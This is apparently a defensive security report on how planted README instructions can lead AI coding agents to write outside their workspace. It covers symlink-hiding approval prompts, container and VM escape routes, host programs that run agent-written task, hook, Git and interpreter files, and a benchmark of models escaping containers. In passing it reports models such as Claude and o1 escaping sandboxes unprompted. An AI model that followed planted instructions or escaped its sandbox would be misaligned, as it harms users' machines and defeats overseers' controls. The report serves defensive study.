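| Claude Code | The prompt named the link | Anthropic rejected the report; current versions resolve links and warn the user |

MITRE's official record doesn't confirm that Cursor's prompts now show a link's target. The Hacker News reports that Cursor's advisory credits both Wiz and Cato Networks, but the MITRE record matches only Cato's finding.

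### The dispute with Anthropic

Wiz sent its report to Anthropic on 14 February 2026, and Anthropic closed it the next day as outside its threat model. Anthropic regards a malicious link in the directory as the user's responsibility, because the user has to confirm that they trust the directory before a session starts and, in Wiz's scenario, then also approves the edit.

Wiz replies that consent requires accurate information. A user who sees the name of a project file while the agent changes their SSH login file can't make a real decision. Wiz calls such consent "formally present but substantively empty". It adds that most of the vendors chose to fix the problem, but doesn't claim to have the definitive answer.

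That count of vendors is weaker support than it seems. One of the vendors that agreed, Google, owns Wiz, as SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* notes. Google also took a position close to Anthropic's on a related report. Adversa AI's *SymJack* (2026) describes how approval prompts for shell commands in products from six companies hid where a file copy would end up. Google declined that report, arguing that the user had approved the command and was in effect attacking themselves. OpenAI also regarded explicit approval as intended behaviour, and called the attack theoretical.

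Anthropic has a point about trust, because if Ana trusts a stranger's project enough to run its tests on the host, the project's code can change .bashrc without any link. But the agent asked her only whether she trusted /home/ana/app, not the rest of her home directory. If that trust covered every later write, the agent would have no reason to ask about each one. Since it does ask, it should show her which file will change, because it can work that out far more easily than she can.

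Anthropic's Claude Code now warns about links in its dialog for edits and writes, but Anthropic's and Wiz's accounts of when this started are hard to reconcile. On 7 July, the day before publication, Anthropic told Wiz that the warning came out of an internal review and had shipped in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before Wiz reported its finding. Wiz lists version 2.1.42 for that finding, and that later version should already have had the warning. The published accounts don't show whether the warning failed to appear in Wiz's scenario or the prompt Wiz recorded came from an older build.

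Adversa AI's tests suggest that Claude Code's prompts improved at different times. In version 2.1.128, the prompt for a shell copy through a link gave no warning about the agent's configuration files. Version 2.1.129 added warnings, but some prompts were still incomplete. If the link led to a private SSH key, the only hint was the name of the .ssh directory in a secondary option to allow permanent access, which a user who clicked the ordinary "Yes" could easily miss.

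### How carefully people read prompts

Even an accurate prompt helps only if the user reads it. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%. Most requests are probably harmless, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, but that may be because they prefer a different plan, rather than because they read plans more closely.

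Anthropic also commissioned an experiment that directly tested whether users pay attention to permission prompts. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

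The figure may be too low for real users, because the testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own files at stake. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing manual approval with an automatic check. The prompts concerned shell commands, and people may be better or worse at spotting a suspicious file path. But even if Ana caught dangerous requests at three times the average tester's rate, she would approve more than half of them.

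In this experiment, the dangerous text was on the screen. Users need the accurate information that the GhostApproval repairs provide, but many would probably approve the write anyway.

Frequent prompts also lead people to turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permissions. Anthropic also found that 62% of users have either used that mode or told the program to stop asking about shell commands.

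### Refusing instead of asking

A safe root like Hermes's blocks writes outside it without asking Ana, so the outcome doesn't depend on how closely she reads the fiftieth approval request. It still depends on resolving the path correctly.

Refusing writes prevents the agent from making some edits that Ana wants. This matters little for .bashrc or the list of SSH keys, because she seldom changes these files and can edit them herself in a text editor.

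Refusing a write also works when nobody is there to answer a prompt. Servers that build and test code automatically often approve every tool call to keep jobs from stalling, as Adversa AI points out, so an approval prompt gives no protection there.

Anthropic's auto mode uses a second model, instead of the user, to approve actions. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans in August 2026. Writes inside the project go ahead without further review, while the second model reviews writes elsewhere, shell commands and web requests. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

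Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the tester experiment. It did worse in an earlier evaluation, missing 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the second model had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic concedes that the change is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

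A safe root can't make that mistake, because it only compares paths and doesn't depend on what the user meant. Auto mode has a similar category of actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, that the second model should never approve. To take one of these actions, Ana would have to leave auto mode or run the command herself. The decision is still less certain than a path comparison, because it depends on a model classifying the action correctly.

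Asking makes most sense for the few files that users sometimes want an agent to change but that an attacker could abuse. One example is the SSH client's config file, which Hermes already asks about. If the program allows or refuses all other writes by rule, Ana sees few prompts. Testers refused more often early in a session, which suggests that she would read those few prompts a little more carefully, but even then more than four in five testers approved the dangerous command.

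## How can writes get out of a container or virtual machine?

A container protects Ana's .bashrc without relying on her to read prompts carefully, but only while the processes inside have no route to the host's files. The easiest way to create a route is through the container's settings. Flaws in the software that builds the container can also create one, though they are usually harder to reach. A virtual machine has its own kernel and avoids many of those flaws, but it often shares folders with the host and may share too much.

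### Access that the settings grant

If Ana mounts her whole home directory as writable, the agent can change her real .bashrc, so she should mount only the project. Two other settings can have the same effect, although neither looks like a way to share files.

Writes can get out through Docker's privileged mode, which removes most of a container's restrictions and gives its processes access to the host's devices. On Linux, those devices include the disk that holds /home/ana, so a process can reach .bashrc even if it isn't in any directory mounted into the container. People sometimes turn this mode on to run Docker inside a container. If a program needs one extra right, granting only that capability or device is much safer.

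The other is access to Docker's control socket, the file /var/run/docker.sock. The Docker daemon, a background program that normally runs as root, creates containers for any program that can send it requests through this socket. It can give a new container access to any host directory, so a process that can use the socket has the equivalent of root access to the host, however narrow its own mounts are. AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026) cites Docker's advice that only trusted users should control the daemon. AI-Jail, a sandboxing tool, used to expose the socket by default. In July 2026 its developer made this opt-in, with an explicit warning.

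An OS-level sandbox can leave the same socket accessible. *One Docker socket to rule them all* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes how the security company Pillar Security found this in Codex CLI, Cursor and Google's Gemini CLI on macOS. All three used Seatbelt profiles that deny whatever they don't explicitly allow, and shell commands could write only to the workspace and temporary directories. But the commands could run any program, and when network access was on, they could connect to Docker Desktop, which many developers have on their Macs.

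Docker Desktop runs containers in a small Linux virtual machine that can reach the user's home directory. A sandboxed command could get Docker to write there. In the demonstration, Docker added a line to the startup file for zsh, much as the README's instruction would change Ana's .bashrc. Seatbelt enforced its rules correctly, but they didn't apply to the Docker process that wrote the line.

The three vendors responded differently to nearly the same report:

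- Cursor rated the flaw as high severity and fixed it, agreeing that the Docker socket belonged outside the sandbox.
- OpenAI agreed that the behaviour was unintended and paid for the report, but classed it as informational and declined to assign a CVE number. It said that Codex's current permission model denies access to such sockets unless the user's profile allows them.
- The Gemini CLI team said that its documentation already describes the risk.

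*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), Pillar's overview, marks the issue as fixed, but the advisory it cites is Cursor's. OpenAI's answer is reasonable if the rule it describes covers every mode. However, the Codex settings that Lisichkin published turn on network access without allowing any particular socket, so the rule may be newer than the version he tested. In both Codex and Cursor, the route worked only after the user turned on network access. Leaving it off closes the route on macOS, where Seatbelt treats connecting to the socket as a network operation.

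Blocking the Docker socket completely is safer than filtering its requests. Some installations use plugins that inspect each request to the Docker daemon. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes a flaw, CVE-2026-34040, in which Docker could drop an oversized request body before the plugin saw it, so the plugin checked the request without its body. The flaw came from the fix for a similar one in 2024. Docker Desktop can also restrict the commands a container sends through the socket, but according to Docker, version 4.46.0 ignored the settings for this restriction.

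An agent that builds software may need Docker. Docker argues that such an agent should have its own daemon inside a virtual machine, because running one in a container tends to require privileged mode or the host's socket.

A container can occasionally reach the Docker daemon even when its settings look right. In Docker Desktop versions before 4.44.3, which was released in August 2025, a malicious container could do this even if nobody had mounted the daemon's socket. Reviewing the mounts would not have revealed the problem, and the only fix was to update Docker Desktop.

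### Flaws in the software that builds the container

Docker uses a smaller program called runc to set up containers. runc creates the namespaces, attaches the mounts and starts the first process. On 5 November 2025, one of runc's maintainers published an advisory, *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025), on three flaws that could each let a process escape its container.

All three involve /proc, a directory of special files through which programs read and change kernel settings. Some of those settings apply to the whole host, so runc has to keep containers from writing to them.

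| Flaw | What runc failed to verify |
|---|---|
| CVE-2025-31133 | runc hides a sensitive file by mounting the null device, /dev/null, over it. It didn't verify that the container's /dev/null was that device and not a link to something else. |
| CVE-2025-52565 | runc made the same mistake when it mounted the container's console device. |
| CVE-2025-52881 | When runc wrote security settings to a file in /proc, it verified that the file belonged to /proc, but not that it was the right file. |

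These mistakes resemble the faults in agents' path checks. A trusted program opened a path in a directory tree that someone else had arranged, and relied on that path to lead to the right object. The fix took more than 20 patches, released in runc 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3.

The repaired runc relies more on openat2, the Linux call that keeps a lookup inside one directory. The call can fail if another process renames something during the lookup, so runc retried it up to 32 times. Some vendors still saw containers fail to start on busy machines. Sarai estimated a worst-case failure rate of about 3%, and more retries almost eliminated the problem.

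All three flaws depend on custom mounts, so an attacker has to influence how a container starts to exploit them. An agent confined to a running container normally can't do that, because its commands start as new processes in a container whose mounts runc has already set up.

An agent with access to the Docker socket has that control because it can start its own containers. A stranger's project can also supply it, because a Dockerfile, the recipe from which Docker builds an image, can specify mounts for individual build steps. If Ana uses an old version of runc and builds the stranger's Dockerfile on her host, the project could exploit the flaws without the model doing anything. CNCF, the foundation behind many container projects, considers the flaws most critical where people run unvetted images.

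Updating runc is the main remedy. Sarai also recommends user namespaces, in which the container's root user has no special rights on the host, or running the container's processes as an ordinary user, which Hermes's docker_run_as_host_user setting does. That setting would help against the first two flaws. For the third, the advisory recommends rootless containers, in which runc itself has reduced rights.

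In an older flaw, CVE-2024-21626, runc accidentally left a handle to a host directory open. Docker explains that a new process in an existing container could then start with its working directory on the host. The same weakness is one of the reasons chroot is unsuitable as a sandbox. This kind of flaw matters more to Hermes's Docker backend than the three from 2025, because the backend starts every command as a new process in an existing container. runc 1.1.12 fixed CVE-2024-21626.

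Copying files out of a container can also be dangerous, because a program on the host writes them. In August 2026 Docker fixed CVE-2026-17106, a flaw in its copy command. According to stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes* (2026), which republishes CVE entries, the code checked the text of each path in an archive, then let the operating system follow any links. NHS Digital's *Docker Releases Security Updates for Docker Copy Functionality* warns that a malicious container could use this to create or overwrite files anywhere the user running the command could write. The attack required someone to copy files out of the container.

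The kernel is also part of the boundary, and every container on the host shares it. A flaw that lets an ordinary process take control of the kernel may let a contained process reach every file on the machine. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* reports 5,976 kernel vulnerabilities published since the start of 2026. That figure is a poor measure of how many would let a process out of a container, because a container often lacks the rights or devices needed to exploit a particular flaw.

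For example, an AI system from the security company XBOW found a kernel flaw, CVE-2026-72018, that gives root access to a process with system-wide network administration rights. Hermes removes the network administration capability from its containers, so this flaw shouldn't help an agent there. Dropping capabilities protects against some flaws before anyone has discovered them. For other flaws, Ana depends on kernel updates, which can arrive late. Cybernews cites a warning from the security company Depthfirst that major Linux distributions are slow to deliver fixes.

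### Folders shared with a virtual machine

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, called the guest kernel. A program called a hypervisor controls its access to the real hardware. If an agent's code takes over the guest kernel, it controls the virtual machine but not yet the host. But a coding agent has to change the user's files, so the host usually shares a folder with the guest. A program on the host carries out the guest's reads and writes, typically with the user's rights.

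On 23 July 2026 the company Accomplish AI published SharedRoot, an attack on Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works with files in folders the user connects. Its local mode on macOS ran the agent in a Linux virtual machine. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, the virtual machine had a writable mount of the entire host file system, and only the guest's root user was supposed to have access to that mount.

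A flaw in the guest kernel, CVE-2026-46331, let an ordinary process become root in the guest. It could then read and write any file that the Mac's logged-in user could, including SSH keys, without a permission prompt. The host already shared these files with the guest, so the process didn't have to break the hypervisor. Only a permission inside the guest protected them, and the agent's code could attack the kernel that enforced it.

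SOCRadar's *SharedRoot* (2026) calls the broad mount the most consequential condition in the attack. It recommends sharing only the folders that the user has connected, and making them read-only where possible. Root access in the guest would then give no access to host files outside those folders. Updating the guest kernel blocks the published attack, but another flaw of this kind would allow a new one as long as the host shares everything.

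According to The Next Web, Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and released no direct fix. A later version of Cowork avoids the problem by running in the cloud by default, but people who choose local mode remain exposed unless they harden it themselves. SOCRadar says Anthropic regarded the researchers' further recommendations as defence in depth. That label understates the value of mounting less of the Mac, because Anthropic decided how much to share, even though the kernel flaw was in Linux.

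The researchers demonstrated the attack on their own Mac and didn't establish whether it works on Windows. SOCRadar found no confirmed use of it by criminals. Accomplish AI's estimate of about 500,000 exposed macOS users counts people who ran local sessions, not people who lost files.

Docker Sandboxes, a separate Docker product that runs agents in small virtual machines, had a related fault. If a user attached a host folder as read-only, code in the sandbox could still write to it. Docker's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026) lists versions 0.35.0 to 0.38.0 as affected. According to the entry on stack.watch, Docker applied the restriction only to the mount inside the guest and left the share on the host side writable. A read-only rule is reliable only if the host enforces it, because the untrusted code runs in the guest.

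Links in a shared folder can also cause programs on the host to access unintended paths. In version 0.51.0, released on 3 November 2026, Docker (2026) changed the product's copy command so that links in mounted directories can't redirect it to other host paths. Since version 0.54.0, the product also refuses a saved mount at startup if the mount's source now resolves to a different directory. This protects against attacks that change which directory is shared without altering the check itself.

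### How well models find these openings

An attacker who plants text in a README doesn't have to know how Ana's container works if the model can find a weakness by itself. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) measures this ability with a benchmark called SandboxEscapeBench. The researchers put a known weakness in each of its 18 tasks. Eight tasks concern container settings and software such as runc, six concern the kernel, and four concern Kubernetes, a system for managing containers on many machines.

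In each task, the model had a shell in a container, usually as root, and instructions to read a file outside the container. The model wasn't told which weakness was present. The container ran inside a virtual machine, so a successful escape did no harm. Each model had five trials per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per trial.

The strongest models did well at the two easiest levels, which a security professional could solve in under half an hour. Those levels included writable host mounts, privileged containers and an exposed Docker daemon, all of which a hurried developer might set up. At level 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of trials. Neither succeeded at level 4 or 5. Many trials cost about a dollar, so an attacker could afford to repeat them.

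The newer Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every public task at least once in five trials. It had a limit of 100 million tokens, 40 times the original budget, so its results aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. But GPT-5.5 had the same larger budget and still failed 32 trials, which suggests that the extra tokens don't fully explain Mythos Preview's better results. Mythos Preview failed 14 trials, and in all of them the sandbox had stopped responding. On a real machine, a crash like that would end the agent's work and might alert the user.

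These rates don't measure how often a model could escape from a patched container with sound settings, because every task included a weakness. They also don't measure how often text in a README could lead a model to try. The researchers told the models to escape, and nobody was monitoring them. GPT-5.2 refused 4 of the 18 tasks at the start, while Opus 4.5 refused none.

Getting the settings right is harder than it may seem, though. During development, models found four escape routes that Marchand and colleagues hadn't intended, including default login credentials on the virtual machine. They also recall a 2024 test in which OpenAI's o1 model found a misconfigured Docker interface and used it to read protected files. Anthropic has seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox with no attacker involved.

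*Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, a summary from the UK AI Security Institute, which helped build the benchmark, notes that every successful escape in the original tests used a known flaw. Patching would therefore have stopped many of them, but it offers less protection against an attacker who uses AI to find new flaws, as XBOW did in the kernel.

### What each kind of isolation leaves exposed

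Users can separate the agent from the host with something stronger than an ordinary container. One option is gVisor, an open-source program from Google that handles most of a contained process's system calls itself, so the process has much less direct contact with the host's kernel. Another is a microVM, a virtual machine that starts quickly because it has few simulated devices.

| Type of isolation | What separates the agent's code from the host | What remains exposed |
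|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | Rules enforced by the host's kernel | The kernel functions that the container may call, and the software that starts containers |
| gVisor | A program that handles system calls, with the host's kernel behind it | gVisor's own code, and the smaller set of kernel functions that it uses |
| MicroVM | A guest kernel and a hypervisor | The hypervisor, the simulated devices, and the host kernel code that serves them |

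A flaw called PwnEscape is a real example of the last row. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* reports that Paulos Yibelo used it to get from inside a Firecracker microVM to root access on the host in October 2026. Firecracker is Amazon's open-source program for running microVMs, but the flaw was in the host kernel's networking code. Two parts of that code relied on different versions of the same packet from the guest. Yibelo's team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the work.

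The demonstration ran Firecracker as root, without the wrapper that normally restricts it, so it overstates the danger to a well-run service. Amazon said its own cloud services weren't affected. Operators of affected hosts had to update the host kernel and restart, because no change inside the guest could fix the problem.

A microVM still exposes less to an attacker than a shared kernel does. Marchand and colleagues report that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends a hypervisor as the bare minimum, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary rights. They also advise developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default. Docker's president, Mark Cavage, says the company's containers "weren't designed for the level of isolation AI agents demand", according to Help Net Security's *Docker introduces OCI-based Kits to package agents and their guardrails* (2026).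 Docker was announcing a microVM product at the time, so the agency's advice is stronger evidence.

Ana's mounts and sockets are worth checking before she changes the type of isolation, because none of the three types makes a broad mount safe. If she gives a microVM write access to /home/ana, a command inside the microVM can add the README's line to her real .bashrc, even if the hypervisor and both kernels have no flaws.

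## What harm can an agent do while writing only where it is allowed?

Suppose Ana's mounts are narrow, the agent's path checks are sound and her software is up to date. The agent can still write to /home/ana/app, because it has to edit the project, and programs outside the sandbox read that directory. If one of them runs a file that the agent has changed, or follows instructions in it, the attacker's code reaches the host even though every write stayed in the workspace. Neither a safe root nor a container prevents this, because they don't control how other programs use the files.

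### From planted text to a command on the host

Suppose the hidden instruction in the stranger's README no longer mentions .bashrc. It tells the agent to create a settings file inside the project, which looks like a normal part of installation. The attack then has four stages:

1. The model reads the README and follows the instruction.
2. The write tool resolves the path, finds it inside the safe root and writes the file. If the tool runs in a container, the kernel allows the write through the bind mount.
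3. A program on the host, such as Ana's editor, finds the file and treats it as her own configuration.
4. That program runs a command from the file with Ana's rights, and the command adds a line to /home/ana/.bashrc.

The checks at stage 2 correctly allow the write, but no check covers stage 4. The agent's log shows only an ordinary edit to the project, perhaps made days before the command runs.

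Ordinary source code can do the same. If Ana starts the finished project in her own terminal, any code the agent added to it runs on the host.

### Four kinds of file that host programs ran

Four of the seven findings that Cohen and colleagues published at Pillar Security on 20 July 2026 depend on a workspace file. The others concern the Docker socket, a macOS sandbox profile, and a list of commands that Codex ran without approval.

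| File the agent could write | Host program that ran its contents | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Editor task file | Google Antigravity's task runner, when the user reopened the project | Google accepted the report as valid but lowered its rating; no patch reported in July |
| Hook settings | Cursor's hook engine, at the end of the agent's turn | Fixed in Cursor 3.0.0 (CVE-2026-48124) |
| Python interpreter | Cursor's bundled Python extension, while it looked for interpreters | Fixed in Cursor 3.1.2 (CVE-2026-73217) |
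| Git metadata | Cursor's Git extension, when it examined a new repository | Fixed in Cursor 3.0.0; CVE number pending in July |

A project's task file, tasks.json, lists commands that VS Code can run, some of them as soon as the folder opens. Antigravity is based on VS Code and has the same feature. Its write tools blocked writes outside the workspace, and inside it they protected .git and several names in the .vscode settings folder. Lisichkin (2026), in *A time bomb in .vscode*, reports that tasks.json was not protected. The agent could also change the setting that makes the editor ask before running automatic tasks, because that setting was in a file the agent could write to.

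Hooks are commands that a program runs at set moments, such as the end of an agent's turn. Cursor also accepted hook settings in Claude Code's format, from a project's .claude folder. In *The hook was already in the workspace*, Cohen (2026) found that Cursor ran these hooks outside its sandbox, without the separate approval that a command should have needed. NVD's *CVE-2026-48124* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 8.5 and lists persistence across turns among its effects.

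The Python case is less obvious because people don't usually think of an interpreter as a settings file. A virtual environment is a directory that holds a project's own Python interpreter and libraries. Cursor's Python extension checked the version of each interpreter it found by running it. The sandboxed agent could replace an interpreter, and the extension would then run the replacement outside the Seatbelt sandbox. The CVE number was still pending when Pillar published. NVD's *CVE-2026-73217* (2026), from August, lists the flaw as affecting only macOS, and only the mode in which Cursor runs sandboxed commands automatically.

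Git's configuration can also name programs for Git to run. One of them is a file-monitor helper, which reports what has changed so that Git doesn't have to scan the whole project. Cursor's sandbox blocked writes to .git/config for this reason, but Git can keep a repository's metadata in a directory with another name. Cohen (2026), in *Git directories do not have to be called .git*, found that the rule didn't cover that directory. When Cursor's Git extension detected the new repository, it ran Git outside the sandbox to check the repository's status, which started the helper.

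This was Cursor's second fix in the same area within a few months. Version 2.5 had already corrected weak protection of .git settings in February, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026).

### Google's reasons for the lower rating

Google classed both Antigravity reports as "other valid security vulnerabilities" and lowered their rating because it judged them difficult to exploit. For the sandbox-profile report, it said an attacker would need social engineering, or a user who trusts a repository containing an injected instruction. Its published reply on the task file gives no further detail. Google patched neither vulnerability, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, which cites Neowin.

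Google is right that the attack depends on several conditions. The model has to follow the planted text, which a well-trained model seldom does, and for the task file the user also has to reopen the project. But developers often reopen projects, and the planted text can have the agent suggest a restart.

Having to trust the repository first is an even weaker obstacle. Mindgard's *Google Antigravity* describes a trusted workspace as a requirement for using the product. Gal Weizman of Forever Security says in Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) that everyone clicks "Trust" in coding tools because they are unusable otherwise, so "that prompt provides zero protection to the user." That is too strong for someone who declines to open a suspicious project, but about right for Ana, who downloaded this one to run it.

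### Files that arrive with the project

Sometimes an agent can do harm without writing anything, because the downloaded repository already contains dangerous configuration. In *Caught in the Hook*, Check Point researchers Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) report that Claude Code could run commands from a project's hooks, MCP server settings and environment variables when a user opened an untrusted repository. They disclosed the problem to Anthropic and then worked with the company on it.

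Git settings can cause the same trouble. On 1 September 2026, Francisco Rosales of Manifold Security published GitSpawn, eight findings in seven coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Hermes. All eight used Git's file-monitor setting to run code. According to grith, a security vendor, four of them had no patch when the research came out.

The program that reads the configuration has to treat it as untrusted, whether the agent or a stranger wrote it, because a limit on the agent's writes can't help in either case.

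### Bind mounts and disposable copies

If the agent in the container creates /workspace/.vscode/tasks.json in a bind-mounted project, the file immediately appears on the host as /home/ana/app/.vscode/tasks.json. Ana may have the project folder open in her editor, which runs outside the container and isn't subject to its limits. A virtual machine with a shared folder has the same problem, however good its hypervisor is.

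Ana can avoid this while the agent is working by putting a disposable copy of the project in the container's own storage and mounting nothing. Her editor then can't reach a planted task file, and a planted interpreter can run only inside the container. If she deletes the container without copying anything out, those files never affect the host.

The risk returns when she brings the results back, to a degree that depends on the method. Copying the whole directory includes the Git metadata and any virtual environment. A Git patch, a text record of changes to files that Git tracks, can't change the project's own .git folder. It usually leaves out virtual environments too, because most projects tell Git to ignore them.

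A patch can still contain task files, hook settings, build scripts and source code. It can also add a directory that Git will later treat as a separate repository. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) cites attacks in which agents ran Git inside such a directory and the directory's configuration caused Git to run the attacker's commands.

The code may also run on a machine other than Ana's. *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that the work an agent returns can include changes to continuous-integration workflows, the files that tell a server how to build and test the project. The server runs these workflows the next time someone pushes the code, possibly with access to the project's credentials.

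### Settings, memory, skills and schedules

Files also shape how an agent behaves. It may load saved memories at the start of a conversation, follow the instructions in its skills, and start scheduled jobs when nobody is watching. If planted text gets the agent to change these files, the changes can still influence it long after Ana has deleted the stranger's project.

Within 24 hours of Antigravity's launch, Mindgard found that a malicious workspace could plant code that ran every time the application started, even with no project open. The code survived a complete uninstall and reinstall.

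Instruction files allow a milder form of persistence inside the workspace. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's AI Red Team, warns that files such as CLAUDE.md and .cursorrules give an attacker a lasting way to shape an agent's behaviour. These files are usually inside the project, so even the narrowest safe root includes them. If Ana shares the project through Git, her colleagues' agents may read them too.

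According to Nous Research, Hermes's denylist leaves three of the agent's own control files writable: auth.json, config.yaml and webhook_subscriptions.json. A safe root limited to the workspace stops the write tools from changing these files. The tools can still change them if the root includes Hermes's home directory or is the official Docker image's default.

Of the three, config.yaml is the most worrying. It determines whether Hermes asks before running dangerous shell commands, what scheduled jobs do when they need approval, and which commands the user has banned. Changes to these approval settings take effect immediately, so a planted edit could weaken the checks during the same session. The file also lists permanently approved commands, which Hermes loads at startup and applies in later sessions. Hermes blocks a short built-in list of catastrophic commands, such as wiping the file system,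 whatever the file contains.

NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw in a sandbox, also leaves the agent's state writable at first, but an operator can lock it from outside. NVIDIA's *Understand Filesystem Controls* explains that the writable default lets the agent install skills and manage its own configuration. The same write access also lets the agent redirect its model requests to an attacker's server. NVIDIA considers the default suitable for development but recommends locking the configuration after setup for always-on assistants that handle sensitive work.

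The lock makes root the owner of the protected directories and removes the sandbox user's write permission. For OpenClaw, these directories include skills, hooks, memory, plugins, scheduled jobs and workspaces. The gateway, OpenClaw's central process, can still read the agent's code and plugins. The locking tool works through open directory handles and doesn't follow links. It also replaces each protected file with a fresh copy, so a hard link or open handle from before the lock can't be used to change the new copy.

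Unlike Hermes's safe root, this restriction applies to shell commands as well as write tools. It relies on ordinary file ownership, so it should also hold on Linux kernels older than 5.13, where NemoClaw skips its Landlock rules without warning. However, the agent can't save memories or install skills while the lock is on.

The lock leaves session directories writable so that OpenClaw can record conversations. It also leaves writable any state directory missing from the agent's manifest, which lists the protected paths. NemoClaw can store hashes of the locked files on the host to reveal later changes, but these can't reveal tampering that happened before the operator applied the lock. If planted text had led the agent to alter a skill the day before, the lock would protect the altered version. Operators can avoid this by locking a freshly built sandbox before the agent has read anything from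 a stranger.

### Making named files read-only

NVIDIA's Red Team considers it mandatory to block agents from changing configuration files, even those inside the workspace. It also rules out allowing these changes through an approval prompt, so the user has to make them by hand. The Red Team is mainly concerned with hooks and MCP servers that run outside the sandbox. NemoClaw leaves configuration files writable by default, but it keeps all of OpenClaw inside the sandbox, so a planted hook normally has only the sandbox's rights.

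A read-only rule works well for a file whose name and location are fixed, especially if the kernel enforces it. Pillar's cases show how a list of such files falls short:

- Somebody has to think of every file. Antigravity's list reached into the right folder and still missed tasks.json.
- The same function can have another location, as with Git metadata in a differently named directory or Cursor's support for .claude hooks.
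- Some programs ignore names altogether. Cursor's Python extension recognised a virtual environment by the files inside it, and Lisichkin (2026), in *The sandbox let me edit a venv, and something else ran it*, confirmed that it ran interpreters from directories called data_cache and build_output.

As with any denylist, the agent can also get around this one by spelling a path differently or renaming a parent directory. A read-only mount covers only files that exist when Ana sets it up, so if a listed file is missing, the agent may be able to create it.

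An allowlist, which permits writes only to the paths a task needs, would have blocked writes to tasks.json even if no one had anticipated them. Lisichkin prefers an allowlist to a denylist, but expects it to interrupt real work within a week and doesn't consider it the proper fix. An allowlist can't protect against a dangerous change to a file the task does need, such as a build script.

### Restricting the programs that read the files

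Cohen's stronger recommendation is to run hooks under the same sandbox and approval rules as the agent's shell commands, so that a planted hook could do no more than the agent already can. NVIDIA's Red Team extends this to the whole editor and everything it starts. *Names Are Not Objects* describes a working design in which a single policy governs both a broker, the trusted program that acts for the agent, and the sandbox of every program the broker starts.

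In principle this is the best remedy, because nobody has to predict which file will be dangerous. But a vendor can confine only the programs its own product launches. If Ana opens the project in a second editor or runs Git in an ordinary terminal, those programs have her full rights.

A narrower repair is to switch off the feature that runs the file. For GitSpawn, grith tested Git 2.43.0 with a hostile file-monitor setting. The planted command ran with Git's normal settings, and also with a 2022 safeguard that restricts which directories Git accepts as repositories. It didn't run when the caller blanked the file-monitor setting, which Claude Code now does each time it calls Git. But Git's configuration can also start programs through hooks, filters and comparison tools, so the developer again has to maintain a list, this time of features to switch off.

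### Recording which files the agent wrote

Cohen and colleagues want tools to record whether a user, a repository or an agent created each file. An editor could then refuse to run a task file that an agent created, whatever its name. Pillar sells a product that records what an agent wrote and which host program read it, so the company has a commercial interest in this remedy, but the reasoning is sound.

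The record has to include files written by shell commands and test scripts, not just by the write tool. It also has to track copies of those files. *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents* (2026) describes a case in which one tool leaves a script in temporary storage and a second tool, itself harmless, installs it as a Git hook. A record that tracks only the original file would list the second tool as the hook's source.

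By itself, a record only helps Ana find out what happened. A host program on a developer's machine may pick up a new file within microseconds, according to Cohen and colleagues, so an alert can easily come too late. To prevent harm, the host program has to check the record before running anything. It should treat files from the stranger's repository with the same caution, even though the agent never touched them.

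### Reviewing changes before the host sees them

With a disposable copy, Ana can read the changes before any host program acts on them. She should read the patch as plain text before opening the folder in an editor, because opening it may trigger a planted task.

*Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a research prototype, Ark, that copies the project to a temporary directory and never modifies the original. Before applying a patch to the copy, Ark checks the patch's structure and asks the user to approve it. Ark limits the paths its tools can access, but a test it runs on the host could presumably still open files elsewhere, so confining hostile code also requires putting the copy in a container.

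*Tracekit Box* puts the agent in a small virtual machine and requires a signed decision for everything that leaves it, including the agent's own work. The signature shows that a person or a rule approved a change, which is useful afterwards, but it doesn't make the change safe.

People who approve dangerous commands without checking them will probably also miss a hostile line in a long patch. A list of dangerous filenames makes a poor boundary, but a review tool can use one to put task files, hooks, workflows and agent instructions at the top of the patch, where Ana sees them while she is still reading carefully. A file missing from the list still appears further down, where she may notice it.

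## How should the two controls be combined and tested?

Ana can combine a safe root, a container, and a review of the agent's changes before programs on the host can use them. The right combination depends on which tools the agent has and what it reads.

### Five setups compared

The table assumes that the model follows the planted text and that no approval prompt stops it. All the agent's tools run on the host in the first two setups and in the container in the other three. Any safe root covers only the workspace. The third and fourth setups can write to only one host directory, the project, and the fifth can't write to any.

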